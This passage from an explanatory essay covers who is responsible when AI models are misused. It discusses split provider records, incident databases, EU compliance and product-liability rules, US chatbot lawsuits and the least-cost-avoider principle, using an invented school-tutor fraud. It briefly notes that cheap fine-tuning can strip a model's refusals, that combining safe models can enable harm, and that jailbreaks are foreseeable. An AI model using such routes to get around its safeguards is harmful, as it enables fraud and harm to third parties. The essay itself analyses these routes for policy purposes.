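The records may also be split among several companies. If the tutoring firm bought its access from a reseller, which used a model on a cloud company's platform, the developer might know only which model it had supplied. The cloud company might have the requests but not know which school they came from. Only the tutoring firm could connect the requests to a teacher's account.

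Modified models raise a different problem, because knowing which model was modified doesn't help much in predicting what the new version will refuse. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act doesn't say who is responsible for compliance when someone modifies a general-purpose model. It describes a test under which a modification that uses a third as much computing power as the original training can create a new model with a new provider. That is a poor test for misuse, because a little cheap fine-tuning, like that of Qi and colleagues, can remove a model's refusals.

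Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can combine models to produce harmful results even when each model is safe on its own. If the models come from two providers, each provider's log may look harmless, and an investigator needs both logs to recognise the misuse.

The two questions also work poorly in such cases. Suppose a fraudster uses the school tutor to write a message to parents, a second service to make a payment page and a third to send the message. If the fraudster could easily have replaced any one of these services, removing it wouldn't have prevented the fraud. Asking about each service separately would therefore clear all three, even though the fraudster couldn't have managed if all three had been unavailable. An investigator should also ask what would have happened if all the services of one kind had applied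 the same restriction.

### What incident databases record

Members of the public can report misuse to incident databases as well as to the police and the companies involved. The AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports, lists the alleged developer and the alleged deployer of a system separately. This helps when a firm builds a product on someone else's model. With a chatbot like ChatGPT, one company usually fills both roles, so the listing doesn't help attribute the harm to the model or to the deployment.

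In cases of deliberate misuse, "deployer" can also mean the person misusing the technology. For fraud with faked voices or videos, the database often lists scammers as the deployer and an unknown company as the developer. That is a reasonable record of who used the technology, but it omits the service that gave the scammers access, which may be the only party that could have stopped them. Researchers counting "deployer" failures could reach different conclusions depending on whether they include criminals.

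News reports rarely give the model's version, the user's access tier or the safeguards in force, and they can't give the total number of sessions with the model. Without that number, readers can't tell whether a popular model with 50 reported incidents is more dangerous than an obscure one with 5. The next table shows what a more useful record of the invented school fraud might contain.

| What to record | Entry for the school fraud |
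|---|---|
| Model and version | The provider's general model, last updated in March |
| Changes to the model | None |
| Who ran the model | A cloud company |
| Who built the product | The tutoring firm |
| How the offender got access | A teacher's stolen password |
| Tools and safeguards | Email tool on, no limit on messages about payments |
| Other services involved | A payment page made elsewhere |
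| Evidence | The firm's logs and two parents' emails |
| Total use in that period | 40,000 sessions |

Researchers could use records like this to compare incidents involving the same model in different products. The tutoring firm may be reluctant to publish the last three entries, so a database might have to keep some of them confidential.

### Responsibility under European law

The EU has separate rules for who must make a system comply and who must compensate its victims. Article 25 of the AI Act covers compliance, and only for high-risk systems. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of such a system, with all of a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or repurposes another system in a way that makes it high-risk. The tutoring firm would probably become the provider if it turned its tutor into a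 system for deciding school admissions.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider, including with technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing where these are relevant. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. That exception could leave the tutoring firm responsible for a model it cannot examine, unless it negotiated access in advance.

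The high-risk rules aren't in force yet. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines in June 2026 on responsibility along the supply chain and on what counts as a substantial modification. Most of the misuse paths for the school tutor would fall outside Article 25 anyway, because email tools aren't on the high-risk list.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, governs compensation for harm caused by defective products that come onto the market from 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, and the directive's introductory text, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, mentions AI systems by name. A person who suffers harm must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.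 A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account its reasonably foreseeable use.

A use may be foreseeable even if the usage policy bans it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out that carmakers have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of their cars even where a contract forbids it. By analogy, a provider that knows people routinely try to jailbreak its model would struggle to call a simple jailbreak unforeseeable. It would be harder to say whether a jailbreak that took experts several weeks was foreseeable.

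The directive avoids the need to split the 17 incidents. If the makers of a product and of a defective component are both liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from either, and the companies can then divide the cost under national law. A criminal's involvement doesn't reduce what a liable company owes, and the company can't limit its liability to the victim by contract. Product Law Perspective (2026) advises businesses to remember this last point when they review their agreements.

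A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, counts as a manufacturer. The developer of a component can escape liability by proving that the fault lay in the design of the finished product. If the tutor's email tool was badly designed, for example, the model's developer could use this defence. A developer that still controls its software is also liable for failing to supply necessary safety updates. This affects developers of hosted models more than developers of open-weight ones, who can't update a model after someone downloads it. Free and open-source software is exempt only if its supplier isn't acting commercially.

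A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence it has. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut this. It is less clear what happens if the company deleted its logs under an ordinary 30-day policy, since it no longer has the evidence to disclose.

The directive still leaves out much of the harm that misuse causes. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. If a criminal used an AI agent to erase a family's photographs, the damage might count. Parents who sent money to a fraudster probably couldn't recover it under the directive, because their loss is purely financial. A company whose network was broken into couldn't claim at all.

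A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove that somebody's fault had caused harm through an AI system. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on carelessness therefore still depend on each country's own law.

### Lawsuits in the United States

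American courts have begun to consider who in the supply chain may be liable, mostly in cases about suicide rather than deliberate misuse. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to chatbots on the Character A.I. app, killed himself. The case is unusual because she sued Google as well as the app's maker, Character Technologies. In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let the claims against Google proceed.

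Garcia argued that Google had supplied a component of the app, alleging that Google had contributed its own technology to the design and that the app couldn't have existed without Google's specialised chips. If these allegations are true, Google took a substantial part in building its models into the product. The judge said it wouldn't be enough if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to a model that Google had made public.

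She also accused Google of aiding Character Technologies' wrongdoing, a claim that requires actual knowledge and substantial help. Overlooking warning signs doesn't amount to knowledge, but Google's employees had studied the dangers of the earlier model on which the app was allegedly based. On substantial help, the judge contrasted Google, which had allegedly tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies' needs, with Twitter, which had offered ISIS only the service that everyone else got. By this reasoning, a cloud company that rents the same computers to everyone has a better defence than one that helps to build a particular product.

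The judge also wasn't prepared to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. Character Technologies had argued that software isn't a product under strict liability law, but the court rejected its motion to dismiss, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In ruling on the motion, the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and no jury tested them because the companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

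In most later cases, one company developed the model, built the app and ran the service. In February 2026, a California court coordinated 12 lawsuits against OpenAI (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and gave people information on how to harm themselves. In one of the suits, over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI in effect argues that the harm would have happened anyway. It says that Raine had shown risk factors for years before using ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)).

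The cases closest to misuse concern violence against others, and they depend largely on what the company knew. OpenAI has asked a Florida court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

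That argument may be harder to make about the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which killed eight people. The province alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI's staff flagged the shooter's conversations as dangerous and recommended telling the police, but the company's leaders refused (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). If that is right, the failure was in how the company responded to what its monitoring found, and a different model with the same procedures might not have helped. A federal judge has since ordered the release of the chat records with most redactions removed (The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits*, 2026), so outsiders may be able to judge how clear the warning was.

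Other claims are directly about access. The first claim in Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) is negligent entrustment, the legal theory used against someone who lends a car to a driver they know is drunk. For AI, this concerns the decision to let a particular person use the system, however good the model is. The complaint also alleges a design defect, which could involve the model, the app or both. Google has argued in another case that a chatbot's changing outputs aren't suitable targets for product liability (Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026)). If courts agree, plaintiffs will have more reason to focus on fixed features of a deployment, such as age checks and account bans.

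Two recent rulings were procedural and didn't decide whether the company being sued was responsible for the harm. A California judge refused to pause or transfer a proposed class action by women whom Grok users had depicted in sexual images, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Another judge refused to halt a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, because related state cases wouldn't resolve all its claims (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

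Courts seem unlikely to blame the software itself. In August 2026 the blog Techdirt described a federal appeals court ruling that, under the main US hacking law, a person, not an AI agent, "accesses" a computer. At the invented security-testing firm, that person would presumably be the dishonest employee who chose the target. If the employee had named a permitted target and the agent had attacked another, it would be harder to say who accessed the computer.

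### The least cost avoider

Narayanan and Kapoor call responsibility for misuse "extremely messy" and say that nobody has a good understanding of how to allocate liability for it. They point to the least cost avoider principle from the economic study of law, which places responsibility on whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, including the benefits lost to any restriction.

Suppose that fraud through a school tutoring app costs parents $200,000 a year, and that the model's developer, the app's builder and the company hosting the model could each do something about it.

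| Who acts | Measure | Yearly cost | Fraud prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Make the model refuse all messages about payments | $300,000 | 50% | −$200,000 |
| App builder | Let the email tool send only fixed reports | $10,000 | 90% | $170,000 |
| Host | Look for unusual traffic | $40,000 | 30% | $20,000 |

The app builder is the least-cost avoider here. The developer's measure costs so much because it also affects every honest customer who writes about payments. The host's measure would be worthwhile on its own, but once the builder has acted, only $20,000 of fraud remains, and spending $40,000 to prevent 30% of that would save only $6,000.

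The developer is probably best placed to prevent a model from helping someone build a biological weapon, because it can test the model and train a classifier once for all its customers. The potential harm is so large that a second layer of protection, such as monitoring by the host, could also be worth paying for.

When someone builds an app on a modified open-weight model to make intimate images of people without their consent, the company renting out the computers it runs on is in the best position to stop it. The model's original developer can no longer control the model, and the app's builder is making money from the abuse. The hosting company can cut the app off if it knows what the app does. If the builder runs the app on its own hardware, there is no host to hold responsible.

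Taken literally, the principle would nearly always pick the criminal, who could have avoided the harm at no cost by not committing the crime. It is useful in misuse cases mainly because criminals are hard to find and often can't pay. The same can be true of a small app builder. A firm with $50,000 in the bank has little reason to fear a $5 million claim more than a $50,000 one, so making it liable may work only if it must also carry insurance.

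Liability that depends on what a company knew can also discourage monitoring. British Columbia's case against OpenAI relies on warnings from the company's own staff, and a company that had never looked at the conversations would have had no such warnings. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, which would make it illegal for a host not to monitor.
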